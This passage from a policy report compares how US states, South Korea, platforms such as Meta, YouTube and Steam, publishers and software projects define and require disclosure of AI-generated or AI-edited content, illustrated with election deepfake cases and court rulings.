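| Utah's HB 276 | Makers of systems with over 1 million monthly users; large platforms; makers of recording devices from 2028 | Images, audio, video | AI created or "substantially modified" the content | Depends on an undefined phrase |
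| New York's synthetic-performer law | Businesses that produce or create advertisements | Visual and audiovisual advertisements | An apparent human performer is not identifiable as a real one | Exempt while the real performer remains recognisable |

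## Election rules for edited and generated political messages

New York's synthetic-performer law covers advertisements for property and services. Political advertisements have separate rules in at least 31 states, which regulate political deepfakes or other AI-assisted advertising, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. These laws apply to the message itself, unlike California's bot law, which covers automated accounts that try to influence a vote. Lawmakers mostly had faked recordings of candidates in mind, but campaigns also use AI to tidy real footage, add to it or draft their leaflets.

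### A human script in a copied voice

The best-known American case predates many of these laws. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that used a copy of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them to save their vote for November. The call combined human and machine work, since Steve Kramer, a political consultant, supplied the script and paid a magician to generate the voice with an AI model.

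The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone and broadcast networks, fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. The calls displayed another person's phone number, so the commission relied on its caller ID rules and did not have to decide how much of the message AI had made. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

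Michigan Legislature's *2023 PA 0263* (2023) is aimed at such calls and requires a disclaimer in any recorded political phone message that is "generated in whole or substantially" by AI. Kramer could have argued that a person wrote the words, but a copy of the president's voice is surely a substantial part of a phone call. A recording of a volunteer reading a script that a model wrote is harder to classify. It would need a disclaimer only if the "message" means the wording rather than the recording, which a person made.

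### How five states define the trigger

Florida's law is quite narrow, although its test for AI use sounds the broadest. Florida Legislature's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2024) applies to political advertising with digital content created "in whole or in part" with generative AI, so adding human work doesn't take an advertisement outside the law. But the content must also appear to show a real person performing an action that did not occur, and its creator must have intended to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue. A campaign could generate an entire film about a collapsing bridge and not label it, as long as no real person appeared in it.

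The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires a notice on a paid advertisement about a candidate or ballot question if it contains an image, audio or video generated "in whole or substantially" with AI. The main test is therefore how much AI contributed, but the section does not define "substantially". Satire and parody are exempt. Otherwise, the requirement applies even if the content is true and would mislead no one.

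The Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024) covers audio and video "substantially produced in whole or in part" by generative AI. The phrase is confusing because "substantially" suggests a minimum share, while "in part" suggests that any share is enough. It probably means that AI must have produced a substantial part of the recording. The act applies whether or not the recording is deceptive, and it has no exception for satire.

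California's AB 2355, now in California Legislature's *Government Code section 84514*, applies only to political committees. Its test depends on how AI was involved:

- If AI "entirely created" a picture or recording, the advertisement needs a label if a reasonable person would wrongly take it for authentic.
- If AI altered existing material, the advertisement needs a label if the change would give a reasonable person "a fundamentally different understanding" of it, compared with the original.

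Some mixed work is neither created entirely by AI nor altered by AI from an earlier original. For example, a designer might generate a picture of a street with AI and then paint in boarded-up shops by hand. A regulator would probably look at the generated part separately, though nothing in the wording of the rules requires this.

Minnesota's law is a criminal ban and does not mention AI. Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* defines a deep fake as a recording or image so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows speech or conduct that never happened. Its production must also have depended substantially on "technical means" and not on a human impersonator. Spreading one is a crime if the person:

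- knows that it is a deep fake, or recklessly ignores the possibility
- does not have the depicted person's consent
- intends to injure a candidate or influence the result
- does so within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting has started.

A first offence normally carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or office. The statute does not exempt labelled deep fakes or parody.

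The Michigan Legislature's law, *Distribution of materially deceptive media* (2023), covers AI-produced images, audio and video that falsely depict someone's speech or conduct in a way that a reasonable viewer or listener would believe. Alabama's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, is almost identical.

Only California's section lists edits that need no label: cosmetic adjustments, colour edits, cropping and resizing, if the change is immaterial. Elsewhere, small edits usually need no label because they do not depict an invented action or because AI did not produce a substantial part of the result. Wisconsin's regulator may also create limited exceptions by rule.

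None of the five states clearly regulates plain text. Florida comes closest, because its list of covered material ends with "other digital content". A companion bill originally listed text where the final law lists "graphics", so lawmakers probably didn't mean to cover text. A written paragraph also rarely depicts a person doing something in the way a picture does.

### A cleaned-up speech, an added sentence and a leaflet

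Suppose a committee that opposes a candidate for state office pays for a video advertisement a month before the general election. The video contains 30 seconds of a genuine speech, and the committee uses AI to remove traffic noise and a flickering sign from the background. In a second version, a model also adds one sentence, in the candidate's voice, promising to close the local hospital. The committee knows the promise is false and wants to damage the candidate. It then prints a text-only leaflet that a model drafted and staff edited.

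| Law | Background cleaned up | One sentence added | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2355 | No label | Label | No label |
| Florida | No label | Label | Probably no label |
| Michigan, campaign finance law | No label | Unclear | No label |
| Michigan, deceptive media law | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Minnesota | Lawful | Probably a crime | Lawful |
| Wisconsin | Probably no label | Probably a label | No label |

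The states agree about the cleaned-up background, but their agreement depends on what the committee removes. If it erased a cheering crowd, viewers might think the speech had gone badly. California could then require a label, because the change affects how people understand the clip. Minnesota's ban would probably not apply, since the candidate did give the speech.

Counting the AI share works poorly for a deception like the added sentence. The sentence might last only three seconds of a 30-second clip, so the committee could argue that AI had not "substantially" generated the video. Yet most voters would remember only that sentence. Michigan's deceptive media law handles this better because it covers the false impression, however short the sentence is. Florida's law probably applies too, if speaking counts as "performing an action".

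Some results change if the candidate's own campaign adds a harmless sentence, perhaps because the microphone failed. Florida would not require a label unless the campaign intended to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue. In Minnesota, adding the sentence would not be a crime if the candidate consented. Wisconsin would probably treat the sentence as before. In California, the result would depend on whether the sentence changed what viewers understood the candidate to have said.

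The leaflet needs no label in any of these states, even if the model invented the candidate's voting record and nobody checked it, though this is slightly less certain in Florida. Other laws, such as defamation law, might still apply. In the EU, the unchecked leaflet would need a label.

### Wording and size of the labels

The required labels often describe mixed work poorly. In Michigan, the notice must state that the advertisement was generated in whole or substantially by AI, even if AI generated only one picture in a leaflet that people otherwise wrote and designed. Florida's label, "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)", is more accurate but less informative. Amy Keith, executive director of the campaign group Common Cause Florida, told Orlando Weekly that it gives no warning that the information is false or that anyone has manipulated it.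 Florida requires the label only for invented actions, so it could have required a clearer warning.

Wisconsin's law handles mixed videos best. It requires a label only during the parts that contain synthetic media, and the wording shows whether AI generated the picture, the sound or both. In the hospital example, viewers would see "This audio content generated by AI" while the false sentence played and no label during the genuine speech. But an audio advertisement must carry a general notice at the beginning and end, so listeners would not learn which sentence was artificial.

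States also differ on how large a label must be and how long it must last. Florida requires a video label to fill at least 4% of the picture's height and stay readable throughout. Michigan requires letters at least as large as most of the other text, shown for at least four seconds, and a spoken notice of at least three seconds if the video has sound. In a 15-second advertisement, the spoken notice takes up at least a fifth of the time, which leaves the campaign less for its own message.

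### California's rulings on satire and labels

California passed three election laws on AI in 2024, as Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) explains. Alongside AB 2355, the state passed AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label certain content around elections, and AB 2839, which banned the distribution of certain "materially deceptive" election communications. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, published a parody campaign video with an AI-generated copy of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice. He later challenged AB 2655 and AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

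AB 2655 failed because it regulated platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling is little guide to whether the law's definition of a deepfake is valid, and the same definition might be upheld in a law that regulated campaigns instead.

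The ruling on AB 2839 is much more relevant to how lawmakers define deceptive content. On 29 August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2025) permanently blocked the law. Judge John Mendez found that it discriminated "based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" (Daily Journal, *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025), so it had to pass strict scrutiny. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but held that California had not chosen the least restrictive way to do it (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025).

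One problem was that AB 2839 covered content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could be illegal, while one of the same candidate rescuing a child might not be, though both would mislead voters. A definition that applied whether the content helped or hurt the candidate would avoid this objection, but it would still regulate speech by its content.

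AB 2839 allowed satire only if it carried a label, and the label had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video. In a preliminary ruling in October 2024, Mendez found that a label this size would fill the screen in Kohls's video and obscure the message. He left the requirement for a spoken notice in audio-only recordings in place at that stage. In the final ruling, he objected to the law as both censorship and compelled speech, so he would probably have struck it down even if it had required a smaller label.

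Neither ruling concerned AB 2355, which is easier to defend. It bans nothing, applies only to political committees and treats flattering and hostile alterations alike. The Supreme Court has also upheld some compulsory notices on political advertisements, including a requirement to identify the sponsor in *Citizens United* (2010).

AB 2355 could still require labels on obvious satire. Its test for wholly generated content excludes jokes that nobody would believe, but its test for altered content can be met even if nobody would be fooled. If a committee edited a genuine speech so that the candidate promised to move the state capital to the moon, the law, read literally, would require a label because viewers would understand the edited speech very differently from the original.

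### Minnesota and the missing parody label

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's ban, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. The ban is still in force because the courts have so far ruled only on who may sue and whether to suspend the law during the case.

The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reproduces the facts. Kohls labelled the Harris video a parody when he published it on YouTube in July 2024. Elon Musk shared it on X without indicating it was a parody or AI-generated, and Franson shared Musk's post, also without a warning. In January 2025 the district court refused to suspend the law. It held that Kohls lacked standing (the right to sue, which depends on a real risk of harm) because the ban did not cover his labelled videos.

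The federal appeals court upheld that decision on 9 February in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Eighth Circuit, 2026). Franson's request failed for a different reason. She had waited 16 months after the law passed, which undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). She had also voted for the law.

The plaintiffs' lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), petitioned the full court to rehear the case. They objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title and not in the video itself. They argued that the statute applies based on how realistic a video is and has no exception for words that accompany it. This is a fair criticism of the court's reading, although a reasonable person usually sees a video's title before deciding whether to believe it.

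Under the court's reading, the same video may be lawful with a title that identifies it as parody and illegal after someone reposts it without the title. Franson could therefore face a greater risk than the person who made the video. A label inside the video would be more likely to survive reposting, but Minnesota law does not guarantee that it would make the video lawful.

The appeals court refused to rehear the case, and the district court is holding it for possible coordination with a similar challenge by X Corp., according to the lawyers' case page, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). On 2 December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* notes that she did not address the free-speech claim. In September 2026, Minnesota's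 attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss X's amended challenge as well, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

The Minnesota case also involved mixed writing. Ellison submitted a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes by Jeff Hancock, a communication professor. Hancock had used ChatGPT, and the declaration cited an article that did not exist. The plaintiffs argued that he had drafted the declaration himself but failed to check it closely enough. The court excluded the whole declaration and held that Ellison had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to verify what he filed. The decision depended on whether somebody had checked the text, as does the EU's review exemption.

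### Montana's altered photographs

The clearest dispute about partly edited material arose in Montana in 2026. The political committee Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with real photographs of candidates that it had edited to add pride flags, preferred pronouns and other details, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation.

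Montana's 2025 law restricts AI-generated content that depicts a candidate or party "with the intent to injure the reputation" of either or otherwise deceive a voter. Campaigns may not run advertisements with such content within 60 days of an election unless they include a disclaimer, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A committee and its treasurer, former state legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May. The commissioner said he would dismiss the complaints, but the court found that this did not end the dispute.

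On 16 September, Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing the law against the committee and Bartel. As in California, the court held that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored to its compelling aim of protecting elections. The preliminary order let the two plaintiffs go ahead with advertisements planned for the general election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). It covers only them, so other Montana campaigns still had to comply.

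The Montana flyers would be hard to classify in other states too. A small flag might not make a photograph "substantially" AI-generated under Michigan's campaign finance law. In Florida, the answer could depend on whether the candidate appears to be waving the flag or standing near it, because only waving is clearly an action. Wisconsin's law would not apply to a printed flyer. California might require a label if the flag changed what voters thought the candidate supported, which seems to have been its purpose.

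The rulings in California and Montana leave lawmakers with a difficult choice between laws that target deception and laws based on how much of a message AI produced. Targeting deception fits the harm best, but it requires officials to judge what a political message means and whether it is unfair to a candidate. Laws based on AI's share avoid some of that judgement, but they cover accurate material and can miss a short, damaging edit. A law requiring labels on realistic AI alterations, whether they favour or attack a candidate, would probably have a better chance in court than a ban.

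### Labelled and unlabelled advertisements in 2025 and 2026

Michigan's 2026 race for governor included several openly artificial advertisements. In June, Republican candidate Aric Nesbitt released one in which he drove a tractor towards a fallen Governor Gretchen Whitmer. An AI-generated version of Attorney General Dana Nessel then told viewers that Michigan law required her to disclose that AI had made the whole video. Perry Johnson, another Republican, published a six-minute video in which he chased his rival John James and tackled him on a golf course.

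Nesbitt's advertisements might have qualified for Michigan's satire exemption, but his campaign labelled them anyway and made the disclaimer part of the joke by having a copy of a political opponent deliver it. A compulsory label doesn't always ruin satire, though a comedian may reasonably object to the state dictating part of the script.

Viewers did not need a label to know that Nesbitt had not really driven a tractor at the governor, and the label did not address the main concern of the law's sponsor, Representative Penelope Tsernoglou. She told Bridge Michigan that lawmakers had not considered AI advertisements that might incite political violence, and that she wanted to revisit the issue.

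Michigan officials had received only one complaint about undisclosed AI in an advertisement since the state's AI disclosure law took effect in 2024. It concerned an ad attacking Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress, that appeared to place footage of her on a folder on President Donald Trump's desk. The group behind the ad, Michigan Values PAC, denied using AI. An editor could have combined the pictures with ordinary software, and the result might look the same. Michigan's law applies only if the group used AI. Minnesota's ban covers any technical means, but only if viewers would believe the scene was real.

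The complaint may also fall outside Michigan's law because Brink was running for federal office. The state does not apply the disclosure rule to federal candidates, although it was reviewing whether the rule covers spending by other groups on federal races.

One complaint in more than two years could mean that campaigns comply, that few people notice violations or that most AI use needs no label. The last is at least part of the answer, because campaigns use AI for text and graphics, most of which would not require Michigan's label. John Sellek, who runs a public affairs firm in the state, said there had been few "fully faked" advertisements but that AI was "creeping into the generation of text, graphics".

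In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the US Senate, published an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking about the government shutdown. Unlike the invented hospital promise, the words were real. Schumer had said them to a news outlet, but the footage was artificial. A small on-screen notice disclosed the use of AI.

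A test of origin is easy to apply to this video because AI generated the picture and the voice. A test of false depiction is harder to apply because Schumer's words were real, but his expression and manner were invented, and these can change how people interpret a sentence. Minnesota's definition covers "speech or conduct", so a prosecutor could focus on the conduct. Schumer's opponents could reply that they had only illustrated an accurate quotation.

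### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea's election law avoids many questions about labels by banning realistic AI campaign material in the 90 days before an election. Since January 2024, nobody may make, edit, distribute, show or post AI-generated sound, images or video for campaign purposes during that period if it is hard to distinguish from reality. Violators risk up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Before the 90 days begin, campaigns may use such material if they label it. For the local elections on 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March.

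Unlike Minnesota's law, the South Korean ban does not depend on consent or intent to injure anyone. It would cover a realistic avatar of a candidate even if the candidate approved it and staff wrote every word. Yoon Suk-yeol's team used such an avatar, known as AI Yoon, in his successful 2022 presidential campaign.

The cleaned-up speech is the hardest of the three examples to judge under this law. Removing traffic noise should be lawful because the candidate's words and appearance remain real, but the ban also covers editing and sets no minimum share of AI work. Replacing the background with a realistic AI-generated crowd would be much riskier. The added sentence would be illegal within the 90 days, with or without a label, if it sounded genuine. The ban would not cover the leaflet because it contains only text.

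## What platforms, publishers and software projects ask contributors to declare

Private rules sometimes require more than the law does. Florida's election law, for example, would let a campaign publish its AI-generated film of a collapsing bridge without a label. But the campaign would have to disclose the use of AI if it ran the film as a political advertisement on Facebook or Instagram, because their owner, Meta, requires this when images, video or audio are "created or edited with AI".

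Publishers, game shops and software projects have their own rules, and they usually penalise violations by rejecting the book, hiding the post or refusing the code. They can set their thresholds largely as they choose, because the First Amendment, which has defeated some state laws on AI content, restricts governments and not private companies. Some ask who wrote the first draft, and others ask whether a scene looks real, whether customers will see the AI's work, or which tool the contributor used.

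### Amazon and the first draft

Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), requires authors to declare "AI-generated" content but not "AI-assisted" content. Cader (2023), in *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*, reported that Amazon had begun to ask authors about AI, and quoted a definition that is still in KDP's *Content Guidelines*. Content is "AI-generated" if a tool created the actual text, images or translation, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". It is "AI-assisted" if the author created it and used AI to find ideas or to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it.

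Amazon's test therefore depends on whether the author or the model writes the text first. An author who rewrites nine-tenths of a model's draft has to declare it, while one who asks a model to polish every sentence of a finished manuscript does not. The second book could contain as much machine wording as the first, or more. The advantage is that authors can usually answer without measuring how much of the text came from the model or judging whether the meaning changed. The test is harder to apply when the work goes back and forth, as when a novelist writes a chapter, a model adds a scene and the novelist reworks both. The guidelines set no minimum, so the added scene apparently counts as AI-generated.

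Amazon treats a translation made by an AI tool as AI-generated, even if the author wrote every word of the original. The European Commission, by contrast, exempts translations from the provider's hidden mark.

The declaration goes to Amazon, and the guidelines do not require a notice in the book or on its sales page. Amazon KDP can ask for more information about a book, reject it or remove it. The answers may therefore help the company manage its catalogue, but they do little for a reader who wants to know how a novel was written.

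### Copy-editing and drafting in academic journals

Academic journals mostly distinguish editing from drafting. Springer Nature, one of the largest publishers, does not ask authors to declare "AI assisted copy editing", meaning improvements to the readability, style, grammar and tone of a text that humans wrote. The exemption does not cover "generative editorial work and autonomous content creation". It asks authors to describe other uses of a language model in the paper, normally in the methods section.

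Elsevier, another large publisher, does not ask authors to declare basic checks of grammar and spelling. For other help with the manuscript, its standard declaration has authors name the tool, give their reason for using it and confirm that they reviewed the result and take full responsibility. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asked authors to describe in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI.

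Under the EU's AI Act, human review can replace the label, but journal authors must review the text, take responsibility for it and still declare if a model drafted part of the paper. This stricter rule suits research because other scientists may want to know how the authors reached and worded their conclusions. Authors can also describe their use of AI in a sentence or two, which tells readers far more about mixed authorship than an icon could.

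### The five versions as a book chapter or a paper

Suppose the residents' group included its article on the water supply in a book on KDP, or its members submitted it to a Springer Nature journal as a short commentary.

| Version | Amazon KDP | Springer Nature journal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model corrects the grammar | No declaration | No declaration |
| 2. Model rewrites style and structure | Probably no declaration | Probably a declaration |
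| 3. Person checks the facts and rewrites a third of the model's draft | Declaration | Declaration |
| 4. Person only skims the model's draft | Declaration | Declaration, but the authors have also neglected their duty to check |
| 5. Model rewrites version 3 after sign-off | Declaration | Declaration, and the authors must approve the new text |

Version 3 needs no label in the EU and probably no notice under New York's bill. But the group would have to declare it to both Amazon and the journal, because fact-checking the draft and rewriting a third of it don't change where it came from.

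Version 2 is the least certain case. Amazon's phrase "otherwise improve" is broad enough to cover a thorough rewrite, but Amazon could argue that the tool had created "the actual content". The journal would allow changes of style, but a model that reorganises an argument is probably doing generative editorial work. An author who used AI only to smooth stiff sentences would have a good case for not declaring it.

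### Realistic scenes on YouTube and TikTok

Video platforms are more concerned with what viewers will believe. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose when they use AI to "meaningfully alter or generate photorealistic content". That includes making a real person appear to say something they didn't, altering footage of a real event or place, and generating a realistic scene that never happened. Edits are exempt as minor if they are mainly aesthetic and could not mislead viewers "about what actually happened".

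The examples resemble the European Commission's. A creator can use AI to extend a backdrop so that a car looks as if it is moving without disclosing it, but must disclose AI footage of a surfer in Maui added to a travel advertisement. Creators must also disclose AI-generated music if it is the main focus of the video, which does not fit the pattern because a tune cannot mislead anyone about an event.

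YouTube also exempts AI-written scripts from disclosure. A member of the residents' group could read a model's entire article aloud on camera, errors included, without disclosing it, but would have to disclose three seconds of AI-generated footage of a flooded pumping station, even if it illustrated an accurate talk.

YouTube can add labels itself if it detects AI content. Photorealistic and meaningfully altered material may get a label on the video or directly below it. For lesser cases, such as beauty filters, YouTube puts the label in the description, so a video can carry a label for an edit that its creator did not have to declare. Creators can usually correct a mistaken label, but not if the file contains C2PA metadata, a standard provenance record that cameras and editing programs can write. A creator whose software recorded a trivial AI edit might therefore be unable to remove the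 label, although it would be less conspicuous in the description.

In September 2023, TikTok introduced a tool for labelling content "completely generated or significantly edited by AI" (TikTok, 2023). TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* requires labels only on AI content that shows "realistic-appearing scenes or people", so a creator must label a lifelike street scene but can choose whether to label an AI cartoon. Small corrections to real footage do not count as significant editing. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, a case study from a non-profit that works with technology companies, lists where to draw this line among the difficulties TikTok faced.

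### How Meta labelled retouched photographs "Made with AI"

In early 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended labelling manipulated media more often instead of removing it. In May, Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label. It relied partly on what Meta called industry-standard indicators, which are signals that other companies' software writes into a file when someone uses generative AI.

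Photographers soon found Instagram's "Made with AI" label on pictures they had taken with a camera. *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a test by the photography site PetaPixel, whose staff removed a tiny mark from a photograph with Generative Fill, an Adobe Photoshop tool that uses an AI model to fill a selected area. Instagram labelled the picture. They then removed the same mark with three older Photoshop tools, the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill and the Clone Stamp. The result looked the same, but Instagram added no label.

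The photographers objected partly to the word "made". PetaPixel pointed out in *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) that AI might have left 99% or more of a labelled image untouched. The label suggested that the photographs were not real, and a photographer's living can depend on clients believing that they are.

The label was also easy to avoid. PetaPixel found a workaround that let photographers use Generative Fill without triggering it. People who wanted to deceive others could presumably use the workaround too, so most of the labels fell on honest photographers who did not know about it.

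Meta accepted much of the criticism. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* quotes Meta's admission that content with "minor modifications using AI, such as retouching tools" had carried the indicators. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which presents Meta's own account, adds that the labels surprised many creators.

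On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which people could click for an explanation. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), the new wording did not change which pictures got the label. A photograph with a speck removed still got the same label as a picture generated from a prompt, and the label was now vaguer. In September Meta kept the visible label on wholly generated content but moved the information for edited content into the post's menu.

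### The metadata categories behind the label

The indicators already distinguished generated pictures from edited ones. Many programs describe a file's origin with a vocabulary called Digital Source Type, which the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains. Several of its categories matter for mixed work:

- "Trained algorithmic media" is content that a generative model created.
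- "Composite with trained algorithmic media" is existing material that someone edited with a generative model, for example by filling in part of a picture or extending it beyond its edges.
- "Composite synthetic" is a combination of several elements, at least one of them synthetic.
- Further categories cover edits by people with non-generative tools and adjustments by ordinary algorithms.

A photograph retouched with Generative Fill belongs in the second category. In May 2024, Meta wrongly showed viewers the same label for images in the first and second categories, even though the metadata recorded which category each image belonged to.

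Using the categories properly solves only part of the problem, because the second one is very broad. It covers both removing a speck of dust from a photograph and adding a crowd of protesters to it. The category depends on the kind of tool used, not on how much of the picture changed or whether the change matters. A skilled editor could also use the Clone Stamp to remove a person from a news photograph, which may be a serious deception, and the file would contain no sign of generative AI.

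The same difficulty will arise under California's AI Transparency Act. The Act's hidden mark does not have to identify what changed, so platforms that read the mark will still have to decide what to tell viewers about an altered picture. A provenance record can also list individual editing steps, which would help careful viewers, but a platform can hardly display such a list on every photograph.

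### Meta's labels since then

Until December 2026, Meta's rules for ordinary posts allowed it to require users to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio that they had "digitally created, modified or altered", but not images. Meta's systems could still label an image if they found signs of AI. If the signs showed that AI had only modified a post, viewers had to open the post's options menu to find out.

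On 2 December 2026 Meta extended its labelling requirement to images. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that users of Instagram and Facebook must now label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. Obviously unreal content and images with minimal edits are exempt, so a photographer who only removes a speck should not have to label the image.

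Meta has also increased the penalty. If it detects realistic AI content without a label, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. If an account repeatedly posts such content, Meta will stop recommending it to new people. Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right". In *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson (2026) expects that stricter enforcement could produce more false alarms.

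Wrongly flagging a photograph as AI-generated may now harm the photographer more than it did in 2024. Meta's old label was embarrassing, but a limit on reach can cost the photographer commissions. The quickest way to remove the limit is to declare that AI made the picture, so some people will probably accept a false label instead of waiting for a review. A Chinese platform has also penalised a user for text that it took to be AI-generated.

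YouTube promises that disclosure will not reduce a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money. It reserves penalties, such as removing content or suspending creators from its partner programme, for people who consistently fail to disclose.

Meta labels whole accounts as well. In August 2026 Instagram renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile" and began to restrict the reach of unlabelled profiles that feature AI-generated people, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* (2026). The label is not for people who merely use AI tools, and the new name makes this clearer, because a human illustrator who works with an image generator could reasonably be called an AI creator. The label depends on who appears in the posts, so a person who writes every caption for an invented model could still need it. California's bot law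 instead considers how much of the posting is automated.

Meta applies a different threshold to advertisements. It adds "AI info" to images that an advertiser created or significantly edited with Meta's own generative features, and it counts generating a background as a significant edit. The picture of a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape, which the European Commission would normally leave unlabelled, could therefore get a label on Instagram.

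How much these distinctions matter depends on whether platforms detect AI content. According to IPTC's summary of a March 2026 study by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every image and video from OpenAI's models. There were significant gaps elsewhere, and Instagram recognised only some of the images from Meta's own AI. Those pictures were wholly generated, and a partly edited one with no metadata is likely to be harder to detect.

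The Oversight Board also criticized Meta in 2026, this time for labelling too little. It overturned the company's decision to leave up a deceptive AI-generated post without a "High Risk AI" label, a stronger warning than "AI info", citing the danger of such material during conflicts and crises. In 2024 Meta had applied one label to everything its software could detect. The Board asked Meta to consider how a picture could affect people who believe it, which metadata categories cannot show.

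### What players see on Steam

Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, has asked developers about their use of generative AI since January 2024 and shows much of their answer to customers on the game's page. The form separates content developers generate in advance from content a model generates during play. For the second kind, developers must also explain how they stop the model from producing illegal material.

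The first version of Valve's form left developers unsure whether they had to mention every tool with an AI feature. Valve revised the form in January 2026 to explain that its focus is AI content that ships with the game and is "consumed by players", such as artwork, sound, story and translation, rather than tools that make development more efficient.

Under this test, a developer must disclose AI-written dialogue that stays in the game, but not a programmer's use of a coding assistant. If an artist generates rough sketches with AI and then paints the final scenery by hand, the sketches probably need no disclosure because they never reach the player. They would need disclosure if the studio sold them in a digital art book with the game. Valve's approach spares developers from listing tools that few customers care about, but players who object to any use of AI in making a game won't learn about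 those tools from the form.

Human editing does not clearly remove the duty to disclose AI use. A writer who rewrites half of a model's dialogue has still used AI to create something that players read, and the form sets no minimum share of AI-generated work for disclosure. However, developers can explain in their own words that a person revised the dialogue.

### Tags and bans in software projects

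Disclosure rules for code come mainly from software projects, because the EU's marking rule and the state provenance laws don't cover code. Projects also have different concerns from lawmakers. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, need to know whether a contribution works, whether its author understands it, and whether the project may legally use it.

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, accepts code written with AI. Contributors should add a line beginning "Assisted-by" that names the tool and the model version. Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code and records who is responsible for it. The project therefore asks for both disclosure of AI use and a responsible person, which the EU's review exemption treats as alternatives.

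The kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content apply when a tool, rather than a person, wrote "a meaningful amount" of the contribution. They exempt spelling corrections, the completion of names and routine phrases, reformatting, and mechanical changes such as renaming a variable. Maintainers can treat a declared contribution like any other, ask for extra tests or an explanation, or reject it. The tag therefore serves mainly to alert reviewers, and it does not show how many lines the model wrote. Contributors cannot rely on their software to add the tag correctly, because some coding assistants add a credit in a different form.

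Other projects ban or restrict such contributions. In April 2024 Gentoo, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, forbade anything created "with the assistance of" AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, presumes that model-written code is tainted and requires written approval from its core team before anyone adds it. QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, adopted a policy in 2025 of declining contributions believed to include or derive from AI-generated content. Its main reason was that contributors can't honestly certify their right to submit a model's output if nobody is sure who owns it. People may still use AI to research or debug QEMU if they don't submit the output.

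A ban avoids the question of how much AI is too much, but only if its wording is clear about small amounts. Suppose a contributor asks a model for a 40-line repair, rewrites 15 of the lines and tests the result. The Linux project would expect a tag, while Gentoo and QEMU would refuse the code, however good the tests were. If the contributor wrote all 40 lines and a model only corrected the spelling in a comment, Linux would not expect a tag. Read literally, Gentoo's phrase "with the assistance of" would still forbid the contribution, though a maintainer would be unlikely to notice or object.

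## Whether the model's share of a text can be measured or proved

The Linux kernel's guidelines apply when a tool wrote "a meaningful amount" of a contribution, and New York's FAIR News Act would apply when AI "substantially" composed a news story. To apply either rule, somebody has to be able to tell how much a model contributed. This is difficult for text because different ways of measuring a contribution give different answers, and whoever checks a published text usually has only the final version.

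### Three ways to measure a contribution

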